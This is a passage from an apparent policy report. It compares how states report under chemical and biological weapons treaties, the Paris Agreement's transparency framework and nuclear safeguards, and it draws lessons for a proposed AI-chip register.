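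Governments can prepare declarations with free OPCW software and send them through an encrypted channel, the Secure Information Exchange System. By May 2025, 67 states had registered users, and 43 had used the system for their 2024 declarations, about half of the states that filed. The system saves governments from having to deliver confidential papers to The Hague, but it doesn't help an office that has no data to send. A separate online platform for reporting on national laws may help more with staff turnover, because new officials can look up what their predecessors wrote. About 40% of the answers to the 2025 request for updates came through this platform.

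### How accurate the declarations are

The OPCW can use inspections and trade records to check whether declarations are correct as well as on time. In 2024 it carried out 200 inspections at industrial sites. It recorded no "uncertainties", its term for unresolved doubts about compliance, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 of the 200 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. In three cases, incorrect declarations had led inspectors to plants that were not subject to inspection. Most of these faults seem to be clerical, and they occur in states that do file declarations.

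Trade figures agree much less often. The exporting and importing governments should both report each international transfer of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical above a certain size. The declarations for 2023 showed 807 such transfers between members, and 567 of them (70%) had a discrepancy. These cases involved 89 states, so they can't all be the fault of weak administrations. An AI treaty body would face similar mismatches if it compared chip exports with imports. It would need staff to resolve them, and it would be unwise to treat each one as evidence of smuggling.

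### Syria: concealment, then incapacity

Syria became a member of the OPCW in October 2013, during its civil war, and its initial declaration has been in dispute ever since. After more than 12 years of checks, the OPCW still could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspectors have raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved 7.

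The evidence suggests that Syria concealed parts of its chemical weapons programme under Bashar al-Assad. His government amended its declaration 20 times as inspectors asked about gaps and contradictions. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, six warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. A state at war may lose track of a few old shells, but it is unlikely to overlook so many parts of a secret weapons programme. In 2020 the Executive Council asked Syria to declare its remaining weapons and facilities within 90 days, but Syria did none of what the council had asked. It also refused to admit the investigators assigned to identify who had used chemical weapons. In 2021 the members suspended several of Syria's rights under the Convention.

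The routine statistics don't show any of this. They list Syria as a late filer alongside Denmark, Greece and Singapore, because it filed its annual industry declaration for 2023 on 8 May 2024, about five weeks late.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities inherited the programme and the false declaration. They have let inspectors visit more than 20 sites and have handed over 37 boxes of documents. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these other sites. The new government could not have declared these weapons because it did not know about them.

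Syria also lacks the means to search for them and deal with what it finds. The OPCW has assessed what Syria needs to meet its obligations but does not have, including equipment for entering contaminated sites safely, the means to store and transport chemicals, relevant experts and trained staff. In May 2026 the OPCW had not received Syria's latest monthly report or its written comments on the assessment. The army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. One would expect such failures from a willing government with too few people and too little control of its territory, although the disappearance of the cylinders could have a worse explanation.

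The OPCW changed its approach accordingly. Under the original terms, Syria would regain its rights only after completing every measure from 2020. In November 2025 the members allowed the Executive Council to consider partial progress, and the council restored Syria's voting rights the following July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The council also approved plans to destroy part of a recently declared stockpile, including materials for making a nerve agent, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation, according to Ibrahim's report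 for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

The declaration was inaccurate under both governments, so its inaccuracy alone could not show the cause. The access each government gave to sites, documents and witnesses was better evidence, though the contrast became clear only after the change of government. An AI treaty body that found undeclared chips could check whether the state gave similar access before assuming bad faith.

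### What silence proves

By 31 May 2025, 93 members had sent the OPCW a declaration or nil return for 2024, and 100 had sent nothing. By March 2026, 92 had still sent nothing. Nil returns are voluntary, so a state with nothing to declare can lawfully send nothing. The OPCW would also receive nothing from a state that had overlooked a plant or whose only responsible official had left.

When a state files no declaration, the OPCW can check what the state declared in the past, which is how it identified the eight states that it queried each year. This works only for states that have filed before, so it would not reveal a country's first plant if nobody in the government noticed that the plant had opened.

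Other countries' declarations offer a broader check. Declarations for 2023 showed that 124 members traded in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 members filed anything for that year, including nil returns. At least 22 members that filed nothing therefore appear in the trade records. Most of them may have had no duty to file, since half of all recorded transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals were too small to declare. Here too, the best evidence that a state had little to report comes from its trading partners.

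Making nil returns compulsory would show which national authorities were still working, but it would do less to show whether the returns were true. Sudan sent one for 2024 in February 2025, when a civil war had left much of the country outside the government's control, so its officials can hardly have checked every plant. States also send voluntary nil returns irregularly. Afghanistan, the Bahamas and Tajikistan sent them for 2023 but not for 2024. Such a lapse could mean a new factory, a change of staff or just that nobody got round to sending the return.

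## Annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors or equivalent of the OPCW. Its members instead exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures (CBMs). A state that sends nothing faces no penalty, so the record shows how governments behave when reporting is not enforced. Some AI proposals would start in much the same way. In the second stage of Scher and colleagues' gradual route, for example, most countries would only volunteer a count of their data centres and large models.

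### Six forms and a cover sheet

Members agreed on the measures in 1986, and experts designed the first forms the following year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). Members added forms in 1991 and dropped one in 2011, leaving six. Form A covers high-security laboratories and biological defence programmes, B unusual outbreaks of disease, C the publication of research, E national laws, F past weapons and defence programmes, and G vaccine factories.

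Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. On a cover sheet, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. Every member is supposed to send a report every year, even if it ticks one of these boxes for every form, whereas nil returns under the Chemical Weapons Convention are voluntary. The cover sheet takes minutes to complete, but to complete it honestly an official must first ask the health, agriculture, science and defence ministries what they have to declare. Governments use the "nothing new" box in different ways, which makes it hard to compile accurate statistics from the cover sheets.

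For the first twenty years, UN staff printed whatever reports arrived, typically more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages, and had no explicit authority to send reminders or help governments with the forms. In 2006 members created the Implementation Support Unit, a small office within the UN's disarmament department, and told it to send a reminder three months before each deadline. They also agreed that each government would name a contact point to prepare the report. By January 2022, 129 of the 183 members had done so.

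The BWC Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to analyse what the reports contain. It had three staff until the convention's members decided in 2022 to add a fourth, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2025).

### Whether states have to report

The Convention does not mention the reports. The 1986 agreement says that members "are to implement" the measures, and later conferences have urged or called upon them to do so. Officials often describe the commitment as "politically binding", meaning that governments have promised it to each other without accepting a legal duty. Officials disagree about what this requires. Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), an interview study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found substantial support both among interviewees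 who thought a political commitment was still a commitment and among those who regarded the reports as wholly voluntary. Algeria told a meeting of members in August 2025 that the measures are voluntary, but that it gives priority to filing its report every year.

At that meeting Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, reminded members that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a briefing by an independent observer of the talks, notes broad agreement that the reports contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. The distinction also matters politically, because Russia, Iran, Algeria and the African members want a binding agreement on verification and do not want others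 to treat a good reporting record as an adequate substitute. Switzerland has suggested that some of the forms could become legally binding declarations if members negotiate such an agreement.

The weak legal status makes it easier to start reporting. Members agreed in 2012 and 2013 to consider a "step-by-step" approach, in which a state may send an incomplete first report without negative consequences and fill the gaps later. BWPP (2023), a project that covers the treaty's meetings, explains that a government might send only its list of laws in the first year and add other forms in the second and third. Japan has promoted this approach, and Bhutan called it realistic for small states. Because of this approach, the official statistics count even a single form as a report, so they do not show how many governments sent everything they should.

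### How many states report

Fewer than half of the members reported in any year before 2021, when 92 of 183 did. The total reached 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57%) had reported for that year, and the support unit expected a new record.

Punctuality has also improved. Feakes reported that 67 states met the April deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020. The share of received reports that were on time rose from 46% to 62%, although the 2025 figure will have fallen as more late reports arrived. The unit did not announce the hundredth report of 2023 until 30 November, more than seven months after the deadline.

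In the same spring, 76 states met the chemical weapons deadline, including those that filed nil returns. That total is surprisingly close to the one for the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks the large secretariat and legally binding reporting duty of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But many members of the chemical treaty were not obliged to file anything, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system works better.

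According to Feakes, the number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The fall may be slightly smaller, because Shearer and colleagues count 128 states that had reported at least once by 2020, which leaves 55 members at that time that had not. The figure of 62 may include countries that joined later. On either count, many governments have recently submitted their first report. One did so in 2020, and nine did in the first seven and a half months of 2025.

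Regular reporting has spread less than reporting overall. Between 2017 and 2021, 65 states reported every year, and between 2020 and 2025, 63 did. The second period is a year longer, so reporting every year was harder, but the growth in the total number of reporting states seems to have come mostly from states outside this group. Many of them may not yet report regularly each year.

The support unit's table of every report from 1987 to 2021 shows how easily a state can lapse. Fiji reported four times in the 1990s and then stopped. Honduras reported in 2019 but not in the next two years. Denmark, which has plenty of officials, reported for eleven years, sent nothing from 1998 to 2004 and then resumed. By 2021, Iceland had sent nothing since 1994. Iraq reported every year from 2008 to 2021, including the years when it was fighting Islamic State. Wealth and stability are poor guides to whether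 a particular government will file.

A first report is a good but imperfect sign that more will follow. Shearer and colleagues found that 88 of the 128 states that had started reporting by 2020 reported in at least half of the years after their first report. When they left out the states that had reported consistently since the scheme's first five years, the figure was 54 of 90. An AI treaty body could expect a similar pattern with voluntary counts of data centres, and would be unwise to assume that a government that has managed one count can keep producing them.

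### What contact points say about the work

The support unit polled contact points at a workshop in Geneva in late 2024. About 90 member states attended the workshop, and around 60 people answered the poll. Of those, 33% spent more than two weeks preparing their country's report, and another 20% spent about two weeks. These figures are useful for estimating the workload of an AI treaty because they are among the few direct measurements of the time an arms control report takes. However, they cover only the contact point's own time, not the hours that laboratories and other ministries spend answering questions.

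Some 42% of respondents had worked on the reports for only one to two years, so they had probably prepared no more than two. This may reflect high turnover, but some of their countries had only recently begun to report. About half wanted help (39% had basic knowledge and needed guidance, and 10% needed substantial assistance). Only 18% felt confident that they knew what to do.

The sample is not random, and it is so small that one person's answer changes a result by almost two percentage points. Feakes warned that the group was not necessarily representative. Governments without a contact point had nobody to send, and those that ignore the Convention were less likely to attend, so the poll probably understates how hard the reports are for the states that struggle most with them.

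Feakes also listed the obstacles governments had described to his unit. Officials lack technical knowledge and familiarity with the forms, have other priorities, or can't finish by mid-April. Some countries have no structure for coordinating the ministries involved. In many, the contact point has no legal mandate or institutional authority to demand the data.

The last of these would matter most for an AI treaty. Without such authority, a contact point in a foreign ministry may get no answer even from another ministry. Customs records can supply the trade totals in a chemical weapons declaration, but laboratories and factories hold much of the information for a biological report, just as companies and universities would hold the information about the chips they run. Training officials would not remove this obstacle.

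Interviewees in Shearer and colleagues' study described some of the same problems. They said the first report takes far more effort than later ones, because officials must work out which programmes are relevant and whom to ask. In later years, they can update the previous report. Several interviewees also described "reporting fatigue". In small governments, the same few people often complete the Convention report, the UN's report on keeping weapons from terrorists and the World Health Organization's annual assessment of health preparedness. Some of the questions overlap, so officials might be able to collect data once for several reports, but arranging this takes someone who knows all the reports well.

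Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that the main difficulty for many small states is a lack of sustained technical capacity rather than political will. This is plausible for Bhutan, which reported every year from 2015 to 2021. It is harder to judge for states that do not report. The support unit says they have told it little about their reasons, even though members have discussed the problem for more than a decade. A voluntary stage in an AI treaty would therefore reveal less about states' capacity than its designers might hope.

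### Whether training caused the rise

Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. It concentrates on governments that ask for help or have rarely or never reported. Experts from 22 countries have explained how they prepare their reports. The unit also offers a guide in six languages and an online course. In March 2024 it opened a rebuilt electronic platform for filing and searching reports. Feakes attributed the recent increase largely to this outreach, along with greater interest among members.

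The longer record offers a way to check this explanation.

| Year | Reports received | Support available |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | Forms only |
| 1996 | 52 | Forms only |
| 2003 | 35 | Forms only |
| 2006 | 58 | Forms only |
| 2007 | 66 | New support unit, reminders, secure website |
| 2015 | 73 | The same, with simpler forms and a guide |
| 2017 | 78 | The same |
| 2021 | 92 | First electronic platform (2018), online training (from 2020) |
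| 2024 | 113 | Larger training programme, new platform |

Reminders alone seem to have achieved little after the first year. The total rose by only seven between 2007 and 2015. It then grew by about 3.5 reports a year from 2017 to 2021 and by 7 a year from 2021 to 2024, when the training programme was expanding. This faster growth fits the unit's explanation. The jump in first-time reports fits it too, because training should help most with a state's first report.

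But the total also rose by 23 between 2003 and 2006, before the unit existed. That was nearly eight a year, slightly faster than the recent growth. Some of the increase came from states such as Denmark that resumed reporting after a gap. Participation can evidently rise quickly without training, so a faster rise during a training programme does not prove that the programme caused it.

The effect of training is also hard to measure because the unit trains governments that request it, and these may already have decided to report. Comparing trained states with untrained ones would not help much, because people from about three-quarters of all members have attended. A better test would compare the date of each country's training with the date of its first report. Without that test, the most reasonable conclusion is that training helped some willing governments start reporting, but that its share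 of the total increase is unknown.

The new platform probably contributed less. Governments submitted only 30 of the first 102 reports in 2025 through it and sent most of the others by email. The platform may still help new officials find their predecessors' work, because it stores every report since 1987.

The training depends on voluntary contributions from governments and the European Union. Feakes warned that recent progress could be reversed if the contributions stopped, and suggested paying for part of the work from members' regular dues. Iran replied that voluntary funds were enough and that online courses would be cheaper. Any change requires consensus, which is rare. The members' annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days but closed on the first without agreeing on a programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting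 of States Parties* (2025).

### How complete the reports are and who reads them

Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024, 38 from national delegations and 15 independent experts. Many interviewees worried that reports contained errors or omissions. Some suspected that certain governments misreported deliberately, and expected states to disclose little that was incriminating or not already public. Others pointed to innocent causes. Governments disagree about what counts as biological defence, translations of key terms differ, and an office with few staff may not know about every laboratory or have time to check its figures.

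Nobody knows how common these faults are, because no one is assigned to check the reports, as the OPCW is for chemical declarations. A state with a question about another's report has to raise it directly with that state, and interviewees knew of few cases of this. Many of them liked the idea of a follow-up process but feared it could seem confrontational and discourage states from reporting at all.

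The forms also miss some relevant work, because they cover laboratories with very high safety standards and researchers can study dangerous pathogens in ordinary ones. Covering those laboratories too would be too difficult for a country with a large research sector or a small administration. The negotiators of a chip register would face the same choice between full coverage and a manageable workload when they set the minimum size for reporting.

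The study can't show how widely governments hold these views. About half of its invitations to delegations went unanswered, eleven states declined, and most of the participating countries had long records of reporting. All the interviews were in English. Like the support unit's poll, the study reveals more about the problems of states that report than those of states that don't.

Both sources suggest that few officials read the reports. In the poll, 29% of contact points never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% (roughly four of about 60 respondents) did so regularly. Interviewees said that even well-resourced governments read selectively, concentrating on neighbours or on states they suspect. Language is one obstacle, because governments can file in any of six languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating everything by hand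 would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's budget. The new platform offers machine translation, which should be cheaper. Outside researchers can read only some of the reports, because about 65% of the states that had reported by August 2025 restricted theirs to other members.

Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which governments see little use for the reports and so put little effort into them, which makes the reports less useful. A small state has a fair reason to stop reporting if an official spends two weeks on a document that almost nobody opens. An AI treaty that began with voluntary counts could avoid some of this by having its secretariat read them, ask polite questions and publish a summary. In the poll, 77% of contact points saw value in discussing the convention's reports collectively.

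Many delegations told the researchers that preparing the report had helped them understand their own laboratories and regulations and make contacts in other ministries. These benefits do not depend on other countries reading the report. Poorer countries also valued it as a way to find partners and attract assistance. A government that had never asked who owned the AI chips in its country might gain similar domestic benefits from having to find out.

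Since 2023, members have been negotiating improvements, including a regular training programme and a review of the forms. By August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on most of a draft report, but Russia was still pressing other members to consider its proposal that states report on their military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The negotiators are due to meet again from 7 to 11 December 2026, and their recommendations would go to a conference of all members in 2027.

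## Climate transparency reports under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change requires much more of its members than the biological weapons forms do. Each party must submit a biennial transparency report (BTR) on its emissions and policies every two years. Outside experts review the report, and an international fund helps developing countries pay to prepare it. The agreement also uses tiering, which means giving states different duties according to what they hold or can manage. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, so there are almost two years of evidence on what low-capacity states do when a treaty lets them choose when to report.

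### What a report contains

The main part is an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Officials can't measure most emissions directly, so they multiply the amount of each activity by a standard factor:

emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity

A litre of diesel produces about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide when it burns, so a country that burns 100 million litres a year emits about 270,000 tonnes from diesel. Its emissions inventory needs similar calculations for power stations, cattle, landfills, forests and much else. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, publishes default emission factors for countries without their own measurements, but officials still have to find out how much diesel their country burned. AI chips would be easier to tally, because their owners can count them.

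The report must also show the country's progress towards its climate target, which each government sets for itself. Developed countries must report the money, technology and training they have given to others. Developing countries describe the support they need and have received. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) treats this description as required, but it is not among the mandatory items that the agreement's compliance committee checks. Information on adapting to climate change is optional.

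### Review by experts and by other governments

A team of international experts reviews each report and works with the government to identify improvements and training needs. This takes a lot of labour. The UN climate convention secretariat's *BTR Review Newsletter* counted 335 expert participations in the reviews of the first 46 parties, or about seven per party. At that rate, reviewing 140 reports would require about 1,000 participations.

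Expert reviews of the reports are behind schedule. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference, records 140 first reports but only 112 expert reviews, so about 28 governments were preparing their second report without a review of their first. The Commonwealth Secretariat attributes the delays to limited funding and a shortage of trained reviewers.

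Governments then question each other, first in writing and then in person at a session. In June 2026, 37 countries presented their reports and 25 parties asked 148 questions, an average of four per country, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Every party must take part, including those that have not reported. If a country's report is more than a year late, the secretariat arranges for the country to attend anyway.

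*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. It also finds that governments and campaigners have paid far less attention to the public stage of the process than the agreement's designers expected. Biological weapons reports also get too little attention, but experts at least give a climate report one careful reading.

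### Flexibility and discretion

A developing country that lacks the capacity to follow a reporting rule may use a predefined relaxation of it, called a flexibility provision. It can use simpler methods, give less detail or report some items less often, but it must say where it has done so and why. Brunei, for example, started its inventory in 2010 instead of 1990. South Africa and Trinidad and Tobago used relaxations on several points, including the years and gases in their inventories and how far ahead they projected emissions.

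Of the 23 Commonwealth countries that reported by the deadline, 13 used the Paris Agreement's flexibility provisions. The Commonwealth Secretariat found nearly the same kinds of weakness, such as missing data and weak coordination between agencies, in reports from countries that did not use them. Use of flexibility is therefore a poor measure of a country's capacity, though readers can expect gaps where a country declares it.

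The 75 parties that are least developed countries (a UN category for poor countries with fragile economies) or small island developing states have a much broader concession. They may submit the required information at their discretion, so the deadline does not bind them. Unlike the agreements that suspend most nuclear safeguards duties for states with little nuclear material, the concession does not depend on how much a country has to report, and no one assesses its administrative capacity. Singapore counts as a small island developing state, yet it reported on time and stated that the flexibility provisions did not apply to its report.

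### The first reports

By the deadline, 88 of the 195 parties (45%) had reported. Many more reports arrived later. The UNFCCC secretariat's synthesis, *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), counted reports from 91 developing countries by 5 June 2026, including 27 least developed countries and small island states.

The compliance committee keeps separate figures for parties with a firm deadline and parties with discretion. The table combines figures from UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). The number of parties with a firm deadline fell from 120 to 119 when the United States left the agreement in January 2026.

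| Date | Parties with a firm deadline that had filed everything mandatory | Parties with discretion that had reported |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 72 of 120 (60%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| Early April 2025 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Mid-July 2025 | 87 of 120 (73%) | 16 of 75 (21%) |
| Early October 2025 | 92 of 120 (77%) | 17 of 75 (23%) |
| Late March 2026 | 104 of 119 (87%) | 26 of 75 (35%) |
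| 10 July 2026 | 105 of 119 (88%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |

The committee counts a party with a firm deadline as having met the duty only after it has filed every mandatory item, which is stricter than the OPCW's rule. By July 2026, 105 parties had met the duty and 14 had not.

These figures don't measure the quality of the reports. Eswatini, a small country in southern Africa, reported by the deadline, but its emissions inventory stopped at 2018 and its system for tracking climate data was not working. The Maldives also reported on time, with data for 2022.

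The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, the official list of submissions, showed no complete report on 20 May 2026. By then 38 parties, including the European Union, had filed their inventories separately, but none was a least developed country or small island developing state. The EU published its full second report on 19 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Segundo informe bienal de transparencia de la Unión Europea* (2026). Counts made before the deadline are a poor guide to how many states will meet it. Mauritius, for example, filed its first report only five days before it was due.

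### The 208 compliance cases

The compliance committee can write to governments, consult them and help them find support, but it does not punish them. In 2025 it opened 208 cases, of which 171 were about parties that had not submitted a new climate target and 37 were about parties that had not filed all their mandatory reports. Only the 37 are evidence about reporting, and they include two developed countries that had not supplied information about the support they gave. C2ES, an American think tank, describes the cases as 208 parties that failed to meet their obligations, but the agreement had only 195 parties, so at least 13 were counted twice.

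The committee notified every party concerned, invited each to explain its difficulties and reminded those that did not answer. It could not change the deadlines. It held online consultations with four countries, and representatives of funding and training bodies joined where the country wanted them. By October 2025, more than 45 parties had not replied.

Some governments replied that they lacked money, data or trained people. Others mentioned slow recruitment, long approval processes, changes of government and armed conflict. These replies are valuable because they come from governments that had missed a deadline, whereas most surveys of reporting problems mainly reach governments that do report. But the committee published a single list of reasons for missing targets and missing reports, so it is unclear which apply to the reports.

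By July 2026, 12 parties with a missing target or report had still not answered. The committee decided to invite them to a consultation in September. Its members disagreed about whether to name the parties publicly and postponed the decision. According to C2ES, about 59 of the 208 cases were still open in August, which matches the committee's July count of 45 missing targets and 14 missing reports.

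The letters' effect is hard to determine. The number of parties with a missing mandatory report fell by 62%, from 37 in April 2025 to 14 in July 2026. Over the same period, 14 of the 61 states with discretion that had not yet reported (23%) submitted reports, although the committee had not opened cases against them. Some of the states that received letters would therefore probably have reported anyway. The letters may explain part of the difference between the two groups, but the states that received them also tended to have larger administrations.

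So far, the committee has done less about poor reports than about missing ones. It can consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules only with the country's consent, and by July 2026 its members had not agreed on criteria for identifying them.

### How Mauritius did it in five months

As a small island developing state, Mauritius could have reported later. But in July 2024 it decided to prepare a report for the December deadline, according to the environment official who answered the Commonwealth Secretariat's survey. A national communication, the comparable report under the older climate convention, typically takes two years.

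About 50 institutions worked in five technical groups to prepare Mauritius's climate transparency report. They included ministries, other public bodies, universities, companies and charities. Mauritius brought in international consultants in October because it lacked the expertise to do all the work itself. Officials had already gathered much of the data by then, so the consultants could spend their time on the analysis. An outside support programme also checked the report's quality. Mauritius filed the report on 26 December 2024 and presented it to other governments in June 2026.

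The climate report had gaps. The climate department had too few people to coordinate the work, and the government had no system for recording the technology and training it had received from abroad. The government had filed its single-entry chemical weapons declaration early, but the climate report needed consultants and dozens of contributors.

Grenada, the only other country to answer the survey, missed the deadline. It had never filed a biennial update report, the BTR's predecessor for developing countries, and it was preparing a national communication at the same time. Recruitment was the main problem, and the national coordinator did not start until February 2025, two months after the deadline. Grenada expected to finish in November 2025 but was not among the Commonwealth countries that had reported by March 2026. Two replies are too few for general conclusions, but they suggest that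 hiring staff early matters more than a country's size, since both countries are small islands.

The Commonwealth Secretariat reached a similar conclusion from interviews about other countries. The Maldives had a permanent climate department and a dedicated project team, and had secured its funding well in advance. Seychelles, which reported in July 2025, had no formal data-sharing agreements between agencies and assigned roles anew for each report.

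### Obstacles that governments describe

The secretariat's June 2026 synthesis draws on the 91 developing countries' reports and on ten submissions from individual parties and negotiating groups. It uses "many" to mean more than 20 parties, "some" for 6 to 20 and "a few" for 2 to 5, so readers can judge roughly how common each problem is.

Many parties told the UNFCCC that they depended on a small central team and a handful of trained experts, which left them vulnerable to staff turnover. Many also relied heavily on international consultants for inventories and projections. Consultants can finish a report, but their knowledge may leave with them, and the country then has to hire consultants again for the next one.

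In some countries, laws requiring ministries and other bodies to supply data regularly were weak or did not exist. Contact points for the biological weapons reports described the same problem. Many parties also had trouble involving private companies, particularly where emissions data were commercially sensitive.

The reporting software also caused difficulties. Many parties found that it did not work well with the IPCC's inventory software, which uses different names for some categories of emissions. Frequent updates and limited language options made the work harder. A group of parties added that the tools were designed mainly for larger or higher-emitting countries, so small island states with little to report spend a disproportionate amount of time fitting their data into them. They may be able to change this when governments review the reporting rules, possibly by 2028, according to PATPA's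 *Lessons learned from the first Biennial Transparency Reports*, a summary of a meeting of about 80 officials and practitioners.

Data problems feature more prominently in a broader analysis. The UNFCCC's *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs in preparing national communications* (2026), by the convention's expert group on support for developing countries, covers the most recent reports of 157 countries. Of these, 149 described at least one problem with their emissions inventories. Data accounted for 45% of inventory problems, methods and tools for 38%, and institutional arrangements for 16%. Lack of a legal or policy mandate accounted for only 3%, and confidential data for 1%.

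These percentages show how often governments mentioned a problem, not how much harm it did. A missing law could cause several of the data gaps elsewhere in the list. Data accounted for 48% of inventory problems among least developed countries and small island states and 42% among other developing countries, a smaller difference than one might expect. The weaker states seem to have much the same kinds of problem as the others, and their main disadvantage may be having fewer people to deal with them.

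Many parties also described benefits, including better coordination between ministries and a clearer idea of what training they needed. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention described similar benefits from their own reports.

### Grants and delays

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that supports environmental work in developing countries, pays for most of this help. It offers a country $600,000 for a transparency report, or $633,000 for one combined with a national communication. One GEF programme allocated $32.06 million to 43 countries, an average of about $746,000 each. Eswatini received $1.23 million in a combined package and still had large gaps in its data.

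C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025) reports that an international initiative had secured funding for every developing country's first and second reports. But governments told the UNFCCC that complicated GEF procedures led to significant delays between application and payment. The UNFCCC secretariat's synthesis does not give the usual wait in months. The Commonwealth Secretariat attributes the delays partly to the GEF's long procedures and partly to governments that apply late. It wants the GEF to offer countries that have never filed a biennial update report a quick first instalment at least 18 months before the deadline.

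The GEF pays through agencies such as the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme, and each has its own procedures. Many parties found this confusing, and some saw it as unfair because countries with different agencies had different experiences. Most grants also pay for only one report. When the money runs out, the government may have to let its team go and recruit again two years later. Parties asked for funding that continues between reports so that they can keep permanent staff.

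An AI treaty with short deadlines would need funding in place before it took effect. Scher and colleagues' draft allows 120 days for the first chip register. Even in a hurry, Mauritius took about three months just to get its consultants started. A grant that a country could apply for only after joining would probably arrive too late for the first register, though it could help with later ones.

### Dropping out or joining late

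Critics could argue that discretion lets weak states drop out. By July 2026, 47 of the 75 states with discretion had submitted nothing, and the second report was due in less than six months. The compliance committee does not open cases against these states for missing reports, though a case might prompt a minister to assign someone to the work. Grants don't remove the problem, since the Commonwealth Secretariat names eight countries that had Global Environment Facility (GEF) allocations but missed the deadline. All eight are least developed countries or small island states.

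The opposite view is that discretion keeps weak states in the system and lets them report when they are ready. Thirteen states with discretion met the deadline even though it did not bind them. Guyana, which the UN classes as a small island developing state, was the second country to report, more than eight months early. The number of states with discretion that had reported doubled between April 2025 and July 2026. Two of the eight states with unused grants, Vanuatu and Bangladesh, reported during 2025.

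The older biennial update reports, first due in December 2014, offer a longer record. Least developed countries and small island states had discretion over those too. By May 2026, 121 of the 157 countries in the expert group's analysis had filed at least one. Only about 80 of the 157 are outside the two groups with discretion, so at least 40 or so of the 121 must belong to those groups. About half of the states with discretion, or more, therefore eventually took part. However, they took up to eleven years, and a single report in that time is a modest achievement when one is due every two years.

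States with discretion are poorer or smaller on average and would probably have reported less often even under a firm deadline, so the gap between the two groups in July 2026, 88% against 37%, does not show how much discretion itself matters. A firm deadline might have led Grenada to recruit its coordinator sooner, or it might only have put Grenada on the committee's list. A fairer test would compare countries with similar administrations on either side of the UN's dividing line.

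The evidence so far suggests that discretion delays many reports and leaves some unsubmitted, but does not stop weak states from taking part. Many of the missing reports may be due to the lack of any follow-up. A treaty could add follow-up without setting a firm deadline, for example by asking each state every year when it expects to report.

Late reports would probably do more harm under a chip treaty than under the Paris Agreement. The Commonwealth's small island states produce less than 1% of the world's emissions, so a missing inventory from one of them hardly affects the global total. But a state that declares few chips could still be hiding a cluster that matters.

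## Nuclear safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards, unlike the Paris Agreement, ease a state's duties based on what it holds. A state with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to its safeguards agreement. The protocol suspends most of the state's duties under the agreement, and about 100 states have one. This is the closest precedent for excusing states with few AI chips from most of a treaty's reporting. The first version of the protocol was seriously flawed because it also suspended the reports and inspections that would have shown whether a state still qualified.

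### The full duties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement that covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use with the IAEA. According to the IAEA, each state must set up a national accounting system, which forms the basis of its reports.

The first report lists all the nuclear material in the country. The state then reports each change, such as a delivery of fuel, within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. From time to time, operators count what they actually have, and the state submits a balance:

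material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − stock found in the count

The result is rarely exactly zero because nobody can measure uranium powder or liquid perfectly. The same equation would work for a chip register, where the result should be zero because chips can be counted exactly.

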